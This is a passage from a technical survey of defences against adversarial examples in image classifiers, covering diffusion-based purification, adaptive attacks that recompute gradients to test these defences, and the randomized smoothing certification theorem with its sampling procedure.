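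Defense-GAN and PixelDefend, two of the defences that Athalye and colleagues re-tested, instead use generators trained only on clean images. PixelDefend replaces each pixel with the most probable value within a fixed distance of its input value. This takes a lot of computation, which slows attacks. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes that computation as a form of obscurity, because a longer search might find more adversarial examples. The same doubt applies to diffusion purifiers, which are also slow to attack.

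### DiffPure

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses an existing diffusion model. In this model, time $t$ runs from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise.

1. Choose a time $t^*$ and add Gaussian noise to the incoming image $x_a$:

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\alpha$ falls from 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises.

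2. Run the diffusion model backwards from $t^*$ to 0. At each small step, the network estimates the direction in which noisy images become more probable, called the score. The purifier moves the image that way and adds a little fresh noise.
3. Classify the result.

On CIFAR-10, $t^*$ was 0.1 for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. With the usual noise schedule, this makes $\alpha$ about 0.90, which is like adding noise with a standard deviation of 43 on the 0–255 scale. The attack can change each pixel value by at most 8, so the added noise is meant to overwhelm the adversarial noise before both are removed together.

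With a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, DiffPure was 89.02% accurate on clean images and 70.64% accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 65.24% under attack for the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture without extra training data. The advantage was larger against attacks not used in training. With ResNet-50, DiffPure kept 70.9% accuracy under an $\ell_2$ attack of size 1 and 55.0% under a spatial attack, while a network trained on $\ell_\infty$ noise kept 19.2% and 4.8%. Nie and colleagues measured DiffPure's robust accuracy on only 512 test images because attacking the purifier takes so much computation.

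### How much noise to add

Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of attacked and clean images become more alike as $t^*$ increases, as measured by KL divergence. But the theorem does not establish how alike they are at a given $t^*$. For a single CIFAR-10 image, noise that uses the full $\ell_\infty$ budget has an $\ell_2$ length of 3.5 on the diffusion model's −1 to 1 scale. At $t^*=0.1$, the attacked and clean versions are still about ten standard deviations apart along the direction of the adversarial noise. Bringing them within one standard deviation would take a $t^*$ of about 0.5, which would also remove most of the picture.

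A second theorem limits how far the purified image $\hat x$ can be from the clean image $x$. With high probability,

$$\|\hat x-x\|_2\le\|\delta\|_2+\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_\delta+\gamma C_s,$$

where $\delta$ is the adversarial noise, $\gamma$ grows with $t^*$, $C_s$ limits the size of the score, and $C_\delta$ depends on the number of pixels and the chosen probability. This bound is smallest at $t^*=0$, where the purifier does nothing. At $t^*=0.1$ the middle term alone is over 26, more than seven times the length of the noise. The theorem explains why too much noise is harmful, but it does not prove that DiffPure removes an attack.

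In the experiments, clean accuracy fell steadily as $t^*$ increased, while accuracy under attack rose and then fell. For example, raising $t^*$ from 0.075 to 0.1 reduced clean accuracy from 91.03% to 89.02% and raised accuracy under a BPDA attack, which skips the purifier when computing gradients, from 77.43% to 81.40%. The best $t^*$ was larger for stronger perturbations. Sun, Zhang and colleagues found that it also differs from image to image, and they adjust it according to how clean the image appears. An adaptive attacker might then try to make an attacked image look clean, so that the purifier adds too little noise.

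### Purification as inference

The reverse process can be read as a guess about the clean image. By Bayes' rule, a perfect diffusion model that receives the noisy image $x_t$ would return $x$ with a probability proportional to

$$p(x)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x_t-\sqrt{\alpha}\,x\|_2^2}{2(1-\alpha)}\Big).$$

The first factor favours natural-looking images, and the second favours images close to the one received.

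DiffPure draws a random image from this distribution. Other purifiers search for the $x$ that maximises $\log p(x_{adv}\mid x)+\log p(x)$, where $x_{adv}$ is the attacked image. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, they minimise

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|x-x_{adv}\|_2^2-\log p(x).$$

Diffusion models do not give $\log p(x)$ directly, but they do give its approximate gradient. If $D(y,\sigma_t)$ is the model's estimate of the clean image behind $y$ at noise level $\sigma_t$, Tweedie's formula says that

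$$\nabla_y\log p_{\sigma_t}(y)=\frac{D(y,\sigma_t)-y}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

Each step therefore moves the image towards its own denoised version, while the Gaussian term pulls it back towards the input.

The Gaussian term depends only on the size of the change, not its pattern. Suppose two candidate clean images lie at distances of 1.0 and 1.2 from the input, and $\sigma=0.3$. The term makes the closer one about 11 times more likely, even if the difference between the input and the farther one looks exactly like PGD noise.

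Wesego and Rooshenas (2025), in *Adversary Aware Optimization for Robust Defense*, replaced this term with a model of adversarial noise. Their method, AAOpt, trains a second diffusion model on perturbations generated by attacks, and then minimises

$$-\log p(x)-\lambda\log p_{pert}(x-x_{adv}).$$

In a later comparison by Wesego and Rooshenas, AAOpt was 85.12% accurate on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of $\ell_\infty$ PGD. DiffPure reached 51.25%, and the best earlier search method that used only a model of clean images reached 65.62%. These attacks approximated the gradient through the search, so all three figures may be too high.

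Like the early denoisers, AAOpt depends on the attacks used to train it, and it may not help in every setting. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, AAOpt was 66.4% accurate under attack, compared with 69.5% for an earlier method without a noise model.

A defender can also describe the change by its physical type. Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, consider blur, patches that cover part of the image, and distortions that move its pixels. Treating a blur as added noise is a poor fit, because the change is so large that clean images from several classes could explain the input. NAPPure instead writes the input as $f(x,m)$, where $m$ holds the parameters of the change, such as a blur kernel, and maximises

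$$\log p(x)+\log p(m)+\log p(x_{adv}\mid x,m).$$

The search starts with the received image and an $m$ that changes nothing, then updates the two in turn. On traffic signs, NAPPure's average accuracy under these attacks was 70.8%, compared with 43.2% for standard purification and 33.8% for adversarial training. The defender must know the type of change in advance, because NAPPure infers the parameters of the change but not its type. This assumption is reasonable for a dirty camera lens, but less so for an attacker who can choose the type.

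### A bridge from attacked to clean images

In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) kept DiffPure's procedure but retrained the diffusion model. They object that DiffPure applies a reverse process designed for noisy clean images to noisy attacked ones. Their adversarial diffusion bridge model learns a reverse process that removes the adversarial noise along with the Gaussian noise.

If the reverse process starts at step $T$ and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the value of $\alpha$ at step $t$, the training image at step $t$ is

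$$x_t^d=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(x+r_t\,\delta)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\qquad r_t=\frac{1/\bar\alpha_t-1}{1/\bar\alpha_T-1}.$$

Here $r_t$ is the share of the adversarial noise that remains. It is 1 at $t=T$, which gives the attacked image with Gaussian noise added, and 0 at $t=0$, which gives the clean image. With $T=100$, about a quarter of the adversarial noise remains at $t=50$.

Training alternates between finding harmful noise and learning to remove it. For each batch, the trainer draws $t$ and $\epsilon$ and keeps them fixed while three steps of PGD search for a $\delta$ that makes the classifier mislabel the purified image. The trainer then updates the diffusion model but leaves the classifier unchanged. Retraining took about a tenth as many steps as training the original diffusion model.

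Li and colleagues proved that if the training loss is at most $\Delta$, one-step purification has an expected squared error of at most $\Delta\,T(1-\bar\alpha_T)/\bar\alpha_T$. A loss of zero would mean perfect removal, but in practice the loss cannot reach zero because a noisy image does not fully determine the clean one. The theorem also does not cover attacks unlike the training noise.

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent with a WideResNet-70-16. The adversarially trained network is a leading one that was also trained on millions of generated images. Li and colleagues attacked this network with AutoAttack and the purifiers with 200-step PGD.

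| Defence | Clean images | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_1$, 12 | $\ell_2$, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 93.25 | 70.72 | 8.48 | 28.98 |
| DiffPure | 92.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| ADBM | 91.9 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 |

ADBM was trained only on $\ell_\infty$ noise, yet it gained almost as much over DiffPure in $\ell_1$ as in $\ell_\infty$. It also worked with classifiers not used in its training. So ADBM depends on its training attacks, but not severely, at least for changes measured by a norm. More importantly, the table shows that under better attacks, both purifiers fall far behind adversarial training on the noise it was trained for, but keep their lead on the other two norms.

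### Getting the gradient right

DiffPure's measured robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 42–46% mainly because attackers computed more accurate gradients. As with MAN, an adaptive attack has to follow the gradient of the whole system. Ordinary backpropagation stores the results of every denoising step, which takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation instead of storing the steps. This gradient is exact in theory, but numerical errors can make it inaccurate.

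Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the reverse process with one that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, and backpropagated through it. Under PGD with averaged random draws, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with gradients from the shorter process. They also tested GDMP, a variant that keeps the purified image close to the input. Its accuracy was 75.59% under BPDA and 24.06% with the shorter process.

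AutoAttack was weaker than plain PGD here, leaving DiffPure at 63.60% with the same gradients, which supports RobustBench's decision to exclude randomised defences.

Li and colleagues computed the full gradient by checkpointing, which saves only some intermediate results and recomputes the others as needed. With 200 PGD steps and 20 random draws per step, DiffPure was 90.49% accurate on clean images and 45.83% under attack. Doubling the steps or the draws made no real difference, so the attack was probably close to its full strength.

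Checkpointing is easy to get wrong. In *DiffBreak* (2024, presented at NeurIPS 2025), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu found faults in every earlier implementation they examined. Some averaged over too few random draws. In others, rounding could make the recomputed steps use slightly different times from the original ones. The code for guided purifiers had a more serious fault, because it ignored the input's influence on the guidance.

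MimicDiffusion generates the purified image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so an attack that ignores the guidance has no useful gradient. Its reported accuracy was over 92%. Kassis and colleagues restored the gradient path through the guidance and reduced accuracy to 26–28% when the defence took a majority vote over 128 purified copies, and to below 5% when a single wrong copy counted as a failure.

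Purifiers that search for a clean image have a similar weak spot. If each step of the search moves the current image $z_t$ by $-\eta\nabla\mathcal L(z_t)$, its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial z_{t+1}}{\partial z_t}=I-\eta\nabla^2\mathcal L(z_t).$$

PyTorch, the software most researchers use for this, drops the second term by default. The derivative of every step is then $I$, and the attack is effectively BPDA with an identity function, no matter how many random draws it averages. Wesego and Rooshenas restored the term in attacks on two versions of CLIPure, a purifier that works with image features. Accuracy fell from the reported 91.1% and 88.0% to 0% for both versions.

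### When the attacker can try again

With a random purifier, a classifier may label the same attacked image correctly once and wrongly the next time. Most early tests purified the final adversarial example only once. If each purification fails 10% of the time, such a test measures 90% accuracy, but an attacker who submits the image ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success.

*DiffHammer* (2024), an attack that Kassis and colleagues examine, counts the defence as having failed on an image if any of ten purifications leads to a wrong label. The limit of ten is meant to represent a login system that blocks the user after repeated failures, but spam and phishing filters often have no such limit. DiffHammer also assumes that some random paths through the purifier are easier to attack than others, and tries to ignore misleading gradients from the harder ones. It left DiffPure with 22.66%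 accuracy.

Kassis and colleagues repeated the test with corrected gradients and a standard attack, which left accuracy at 17.19%. They also propose improving the defence by purifying each image several times and returning the most common label. If each purification fails independently 10% of the time, more than half of ten will fail for only about one image in 7,000. But voting can't correct the label of an image that most purifications get wrong, and DiffPure's accuracy with a vote over ten copies was 39.45%.

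These are the main results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The classifiers vary in size, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Test | How the attack computed gradients | What counted as a failure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA, reported by Nie and colleagues | Skipped the purifier | One wrong label | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | One wrong label | 70.64% |
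| Lee and Kim | Shorter reverse process | One wrong label | 46.84% |
| Li and colleagues | Checkpointing | One wrong label | 45.83% |
| *DiffHammer* | Faulty checkpointing | Any wrong label in ten | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Corrected checkpointing | Any wrong label in ten | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Corrected checkpointing | Wrong majority of ten | 39.45% |

The 17.19% probably exaggerates what an attacker could achieve with ten submissions. The attack checks ten purifications at each of up to 100 steps and stops at the first wrong label, so it may check up to 1,000 purifications as it alters one image. If each had a 1% chance of producing a wrong label, the attack would almost certainly find one, but submitting the final image ten more times would have only about a 10% chance of producing another. The majority-vote figure depends less on luck and better estimates the accuracy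 of a sensible deployment. It is still below the 47.0% accuracy that Mądry and colleagues' much older network kept when Athalye and colleagues attacked it.

### Does the attack steer the diffusion model?

Advocates of diffusion purifiers argue that the reverse process leads back to natural images, so adversarial noise is unlikely to survive it. Kassis and colleagues reply that the network estimating the score is itself vulnerable. Let $\hat x$ be the random purified image, and $M_y(\hat x)$ the probability that the classifier gives it the true label. An adaptive attack lowers the average $\mathbb{E}[M_y(\hat x)]$ by following its gradient through every denoising step. Kassis and colleagues prove that this changes the distribution of purified images in the attacker's favour. The attack can therefore make the purifier produce an adversarial image, without needing the original noise to survive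 purification.

They describe this as optimising the diffusion model's weights, which is confusing because the stored weights stay the same. The changing input alters what the network computes at each step. The theorem is close to a restatement of the chain rule and would hold for almost any differentiable purifier. It undermines the idea that a purifier is a fixed filter, but it does not show how far an attacker can steer the output within a given budget. That depends on how much they can exploit the score network's errors, which only experiments can measure.

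The experiments support the practical claim that an attacker needs accurate gradients more than specialised techniques. With correct gradients, DiffHammer and another specialised attack reduced DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy to 38.28% and 39.45%, almost the same as under the standard attack. Against GDMP, DiffHammer was less effective than the standard attack, leaving accuracy at 25.39% instead of 16.8%.

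*Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) also starts from the premise that pre-trained diffusion models are not robust. It adds guidance to make the reverse process more robust without retraining the diffusion model. In Wesego and Rooshenas's comparison, this method had 64.06% accuracy and DiffPure had 51.25% under the same PGD attack.

### Low-frequency noise and TARO

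The majority vote resists ordinary attacks partly because these attacks change neighbouring pixels in different directions, creating fine patterns that Gaussian noise easily masks. Kassis and colleagues therefore designed an attack that produces low-frequency noise, which varies gradually across the image. It passes the image through a chain of filters that replace each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Each pixel has its own weights, and the attack adjusts these together with a direct change to the image until the classifier fails.

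Under this attack, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 3%, even with a vote over 128 copies. On ImageNet it was 0% with all three classifiers tested. An adversarially trained classifier did not help; accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.78%.

The attack must keep LPIPS, a measure of visual difference computed by a neural network, below 0.05 rather than stay within a norm budget. Earlier work found changes below this threshold hard to notice. The attacker can make much larger pixel changes than an 8/255 budget allows, so the 3% result is not comparable with the 39.45% at 8/255. It is still strong evidence against the claim that purifiers resist attacks of any kind, including the unfamiliar changes against which they were supposed to be most useful.

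Wesego and Rooshenas's 2026 purifier, TARO, answers this attack by using the diffusion model at several noise levels in each step of its search. Denoising at a high noise level gives a coarse estimate $u_c$, which suppresses adversarial noise but may lose details. A low noise level gives a finer estimate $u_f$, which keeps the details but may keep some of the attack. TARO moves the image towards

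$$u_c+\gamma(u_f-u_c).$$

With $\gamma=1$, the target is the fine estimate. The best results against $\ell_\infty$ attacks came from $\gamma=1.5$, which moves the target past the fine estimate. For example, if the coarse estimate of a pixel is 0.40 and the fine estimate is 0.50, $\gamma=1.5$ gives a target of 0.55.

In these tests, DiffPure scored 0% under the low-frequency attack, AAOpt scored 85.41%, and TARO combined with AAOpt's noise model scored 90.10%. The result is encouraging for learned noise models, but it comes from only 64 images, so sampling error alone is about seven percentage points either way. The combined defence did slightly worse under a norm-bounded attack, at 87.50%, even though that attack was far weaker against DiffPure. The low-frequency attack may therefore be poorly suited to attacking TARO.

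The other results depend heavily on how the attack handles TARO's search. Without the learned noise model, TARO was 88.27% accurate under PGD with approximate gradients. When AutoAttack followed the full search on 128 images, TARO's accuracy was 71.09%, slightly below the 74.22% of an earlier method. AAOpt's accuracy hardly changed, at 85.54%, so the learned noise model seems to account for most of the difference under the stronger test. But Lee and Kim found AutoAttack much weaker than PGD against random purifiers. A PGD attack that followed the full search for hundreds of steps, with many random draws, would be a harder test of these defences.

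### Removal, randomness and smoothing

A purifier can defeat an attack without removing its noise, if randomness keeps the attacker from finding the right direction in which to perturb the input. Nie and colleagues' early results with DiffPure suggested this. When they made its reverse process deterministic, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, although clean accuracy rose slightly. In 2024, Yiming Liu and colleagues argued that diffusion purifiers are robust mainly because of randomness, and that their ability to remove adversarial noise might be limited.

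Under Li and colleagues' stronger attack, the random version had 45.83% accuracy and the deterministic one 41.21%, so most of the earlier 31-point gap came from an attack that worked poorly against randomness. The long reverse process also contributed little, because the deterministic version did just as well with one denoising step (41.41%) as with a hundred. That leaves the initial Gaussian noise and a good denoiser as the source of the robustness. They do help, since an undefended network has no accuracy under such attacks, but this explanation is much simpler than the original account of DiffPure. *PurSAMERE* (2026) goes further and makes the purifier deterministic, on the grounds that randomness weakens robustness against an informed attacker.

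Purifiers remove noise that attackers did not design to survive them. On photographs of house numbers, DiffPure was 93.93% accurate on clean images and 91.49% accurate on adversarial examples made against the undefended classifier. However, noise that survives one purifier tends to survive others. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked a classifier through one diffusion purifier, then tested the same images with eight other purifiers in front of that classifier, including DiffPure, simple blurring and JPEG compression. With a perturbation budget of only 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average.

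Wang and colleagues also mapped where in an image each defence is sensitive to adversarial noise, and found that related defences are sensitive in similar places. Attacks made through weak purifiers transferred poorly to diffusion purifiers, so diffusion models remove some noise that simple filters leave behind. But the noise that gets past a diffusion model often gets past a blur filter too, which suggests that both mainly suppress fine detail. The success of low-frequency noise fits this explanation.

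The attacker in these tests knew the classifier but had no access to the purifier in front of it. Therefore, keeping a purifier secret or switching at random between several offers little protection if a similar purifier is public.

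## Can added random noise give a provable guarantee?

Randomized smoothing comes with a proof that an image's label survives a small perturbation. It chooses the label by a vote among noisy copies of the image, and a small perturbation can change only a limited share of the votes. DiffPure adds Gaussian noise to each image, and other defences add random noise inside the network, but these methods have no such proof.

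### Noise inside the network

Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, added fresh noise to a network's weights each time it ran. A weight $v$ becomes $v+\alpha\eta$, where $\eta$ is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation as the weights in that layer. The network learns one $\alpha$ per layer. Ordinary training nearly removed the noise, since noise increases the training loss. Every $\alpha$ fell below 0.01, and accuracy under PGD was 0%. Rakin and colleagues therefore trained on attacked images and left the noise on while PGD computed its gradients. Some early layers then kept substantial noise. A ResNet-20 reached 45.94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under seven-step PGD at 8/255, 6.8 points more than with adversarial training alone.

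Each step of that attack followed the gradient for a single random draw. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, averaged the gradient over 25 draws instead. They tested a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with a budget of 4/255. The injected noise seemed to raise accuracy under PGD from 50.94% to 60.60% when the attack didn't average, but with averaging accuracy was 44.50%, lower than for the same network without noise. They tried five versions of the noise at two budgets, and all ten ResNet-50 networks did worse than the plain ones.

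The noise probably did harm because it also weakened the attacks used in training, as thermometer encoding did. Clean accuracy rose from 78.12% to 82.02%, as expected when training on weaker attacks. Parametric noise injection had also passed the usual checks for gradient masking, so Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack that averages gradients. According to *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026), such attacks have often defeated other randomised defences that lack a certificate.

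### The smoothing theorem

Randomized smoothing starts from any classifier $f$, called the base classifier, and builds a new classifier $g$ from it:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ P\big(f(x+\epsilon)=c\big),\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The base classifier labels many copies of the image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every colour value. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the most frequent label.

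Mathias Lécuyer and co-workers gave the first proof that added random noise can guarantee robustness, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018). Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect a published result, usually by adding noise. The paper treats pixels like records, so the noise limits how much a small change to the image can affect the classifier's output. Other researchers used Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, to prove a larger radius within which no change to the image can alter the prediction. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) then found the largest radius that the class probabilities alone can guarantee. Their approach analyses the worst possible base classifier. It is also the most effective in practice according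 to *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure.

Suppose $f$ gives the label $A$ to noisy copies of $x$ with probability at least $p_A$, and any other label with probability at most $p_B$, where $p_A>p_B$. Then $g$ returns $A$ for every perturbed image $x+\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_2<R$, where

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

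As before, $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a value drawn from a standard bell curve is below $t$. To see why the theorem holds, we can fix a perturbation $\delta$ and look for the base classifier it would harm most.

1. Noisy copies of the original image follow a bell curve centred at $x$, and noisy copies of the attacked image follow the same curve centred at $x+\delta$. At any point $z$, the second density divided by the first is
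$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{\delta^\top(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$
which depends only on how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of $\delta$, and grows with that distance.
2. Consider all regions that have probability $p_A$ under the first curve. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of statistical tests, the region with the least probability under the second curve consists of the points where this ratio is smallest.
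3. In the worst case, then, $f$ returns $A$ on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$. The attack moves the centre of the curve $\|\delta\|_2$ closer to that boundary (or past it), so the probability of $A$ falls to $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$.
4. By the same reasoning, the probability of any other label can rise to at most $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$.
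5. $A$ keeps its lead as long as the probability in step 3 exceeds the one in step 4. Solving for $\|\delta\|_2$ gives $R$.

For example, let $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)=-1.28$, the radius is $0.25\times2.56=0.64$, which is more than the standard $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. A perturbation of length 0.3 can reduce the share of votes for $A$ from 90% to 75% at worst, and one of length 0.64 can reduce it to 50%.

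With two classes, $R$ equals $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which is also Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance to a flat boundary, given the error rate in random noise. The formula only estimates the distance to the closest error for an ordinary network, but for the smoothed classifier it gives a minimum distance that holds for any $f$, however large or irregular. Nobody can improve the radius without knowing more about $f$, because if the boundary is flat, some perturbation slightly longer than $R$ changes the label. An attacker cannot get past the guarantee by averaging over the noise, because $g$ is defined by the full distribution of votes, not by any single draw.

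### Estimating the probabilities

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling.

1. Label 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as $A$.
2. Label 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often $A$ comes up.
3. Use the count to compute a lower bound on $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return $A$ with the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, using the bound for $p_A$ and taking $p_B$ to be at most $1-p_A$. Otherwise, abstain.

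Step 2 needs new copies because the most common label in a small sample may be overrepresented there by chance. If the classifier labels 90,000 of the 100,000 copies $A$, the lower bound is about 0.897, and with $\sigma=0.5$ the certified radius is 0.63 instead of 0.64.

Each image's certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of misleading samples. Over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, that allows for up to ten wrong certificates on average. An attacker cannot exploit this chance directly if the system draws new noise for every query.

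A deployed classifier receives only the input image, which an attacker may have altered. If the certified radius around that image is larger than the attacker's budget, the clean original lies within that radius and would get the same label. The label may still be wrong, because the smoothed classifier can misclassify clean images.

Attackers can also make the system abstain by choosing a perturbation, just inside the radius, that splits the votes almost evenly. Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12% of clean ImageNet photographs when it used 100 copies per prediction and on 1% when it used 10,000.

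The number of copies limits the radius even when every vote agrees. If all $n$ copies get the label $A$, the lower bound on $p_A$ at 99.9% confidence is $0.001^{1/n}$. For 100,000 copies this is 0.99993, which gives

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.99993)\approx3.8\,\sigma.$$

A classifier that returned the same label for every input would be robust to any perturbation, but this procedure could not certify it beyond $3.8\sigma$. The limit is $3.2\sigma$ with 10,000 copies and about $4.3\sigma$ with a million, so a defender has to increase $\sigma$ to certify a much larger radius.

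### Helping the base classifier label noisy images

Increasing $\sigma$ makes the images harder to label. At $\sigma=0.5$, the noise in a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 27.7, about 43 times the radius of 0.64 in the example. Ordinary networks fail with much less noise. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes a network whose accuracy fell to chance when noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 was injected only at test time.

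Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier on images with the same noise it would later face. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, measured the effect of this training on CIFAR-10 with $\sigma=0.5$. At a radius of 0.25, certified accuracy was 4.8% for a network trained on clean images and 51.8% for one trained with noise.

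On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. They used more noise for the larger radii, which lowered accuracy without an attack from 67% to 57% and then to 44%. At the time, no certified defence except smoothing had worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. Later researchers improved the base classifier by training it on adversarial examples, or by training it to give all noisy copies of an image the same label.

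In 2020, Hadi Salman and co-workers smoothed an ordinary classifier without retraining it, by placing in front of it a denoiser trained to remove the Gaussian noise. The theorem applies to the denoiser and the classifier together as $f$. If the denoiser works badly, $p_A$ falls and the radius shrinks, but the certificate remains valid.

Two years later, Nicholas Carlini and co-workers replaced the custom denoiser with an off-the-shelf diffusion model. Their method, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe it in *DiffSmooth*, first finds the time $t$ at which the diffusion model expects the same amount of noise as smoothing adds:

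$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}.$$

Smoothing noise of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale is 0.5 on a diffusion model's −1-to-1 scale, so $\bar\alpha_t=1/(1+0.5^2)=0.8$. The method multiplies the noisy image by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ and uses the model to estimate the clean image in a single step. DiffPure performs nearly the same operations, but it classifies only one or a few purified images and provides no lower bound on $p_A$.

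Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) tested Carlini and co-workers' denoising method on ImageNet with $\sigma=0.5$ in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*. Certified accuracy was 64.4% at a radius of 0.5 and 52.4% at 1.0, compared with Cohen and colleagues' 49% and 37%. The classifier was also much larger and more accurate than Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-50, so the denoiser accounts for only part of the improvement.

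Denoising takes most of the computation. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, certifying one ImageNet photograph with 10,000 copies took 553 seconds to denoise the copies and 11 seconds to classify them. They therefore denoise each copy once, then add a smaller amount of noise to the result several times and average the classifier's outputs. On CIFAR-10, this raised the best certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 from 39.4% to 43.6%.

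Diffusion models also make small errors in estimating the noise, so the denoised images differ from those the classifier was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports higher certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet after training the classifier to tolerate these errors. Chen and colleagues' smoothed diffusion classifiers are another strong option at small radii but need far more computation per image.

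### A different noise level for each image

The best $\sigma$ varies from image to image. In an illustration from Sun and colleagues, one image has a certified radius of 1.6 at $\sigma=0.5$ and zero at both 0.25 and 1.0. Another has radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 at the same three levels. Choosing the wrong level would reduce the first image's radius to zero but the second's by only 0.1.

Picking the best $\sigma$ for each incoming image would be unsafe, because the theorem compares the votes for $x$ and $x+\delta$ under the same noise, and an attacker's perturbation might change which $\sigma$ the system picks. Sun and colleagues solve this by smoothing the choice of $\sigma$ as well. One smoothed classifier chooses a noise level and certifies that the choice stays the same within a radius $R_\sigma$. A second one labels the image using that noise level and certifies the label within a radius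 $R_c$. Both certificates hold within the smaller of the two radii. Each certificate is allowed half of the 0.1% chance of error.

Their proof relies on a limit on how fast $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ can change. For a fixed noise level, it changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance the image moves. This holds wherever $\sigma$ is constant, so the choice of $\sigma$ outside the certified radius does not matter. Sun and colleagues also formalised all their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. The check covers the mathematics but not the program that draws and counts the samples.

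The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, using 10,000 noisy copies of each image. The results for fixed noise levels come from Carlini and co-workers' method without further training. Multiscale is an earlier method that, like Dual Randomized Smoothing, varies the noise. Both include some fine-tuning.

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
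| Fixed $\sigma=0.25$ | 86.61 | 57.02 | 35.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed $\sigma=0.5$ | 73.49 | 49.46 | 38.20 | 19.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed $\sigma=1.0$ | 47.98 | 32.17 | 25.16 | 14.49 | 7.32 | 4.89 |
| Multiscale | 76.51 | 39.15 | 28.46 | 15.95 | 7.91 | 5.31 |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 70.53 | 45.27 | 34.15 | 17.84 | 8.83 | 6.65 |

The zeros are due to the limit of $3.2\sigma$ for 10,000 copies, which is 0.8 at $\sigma=0.25$ and 1.6 at $\sigma=0.5$.

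Dual Randomized Smoothing beats Multiscale at every radius above zero in the table. At a radius of 0.5, the gain is 6.1 percentage points (the 15.6% in the paper's abstract is relative). But a defender who knows which radius matters can usually do better with a fixed noise level. Up to a radius of 1.25, at least one fixed level has higher certified accuracy than the dual method. On ImageNet, this is true at all five radii that Sun and colleagues report, from 0 to 2.0. The dual method is therefore most useful when a single classifier has to give reasonable guarantees at both small and large radii. It takes 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, about 60% more than the 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing.

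### Why $\ell_\infty$ certificates are so weak

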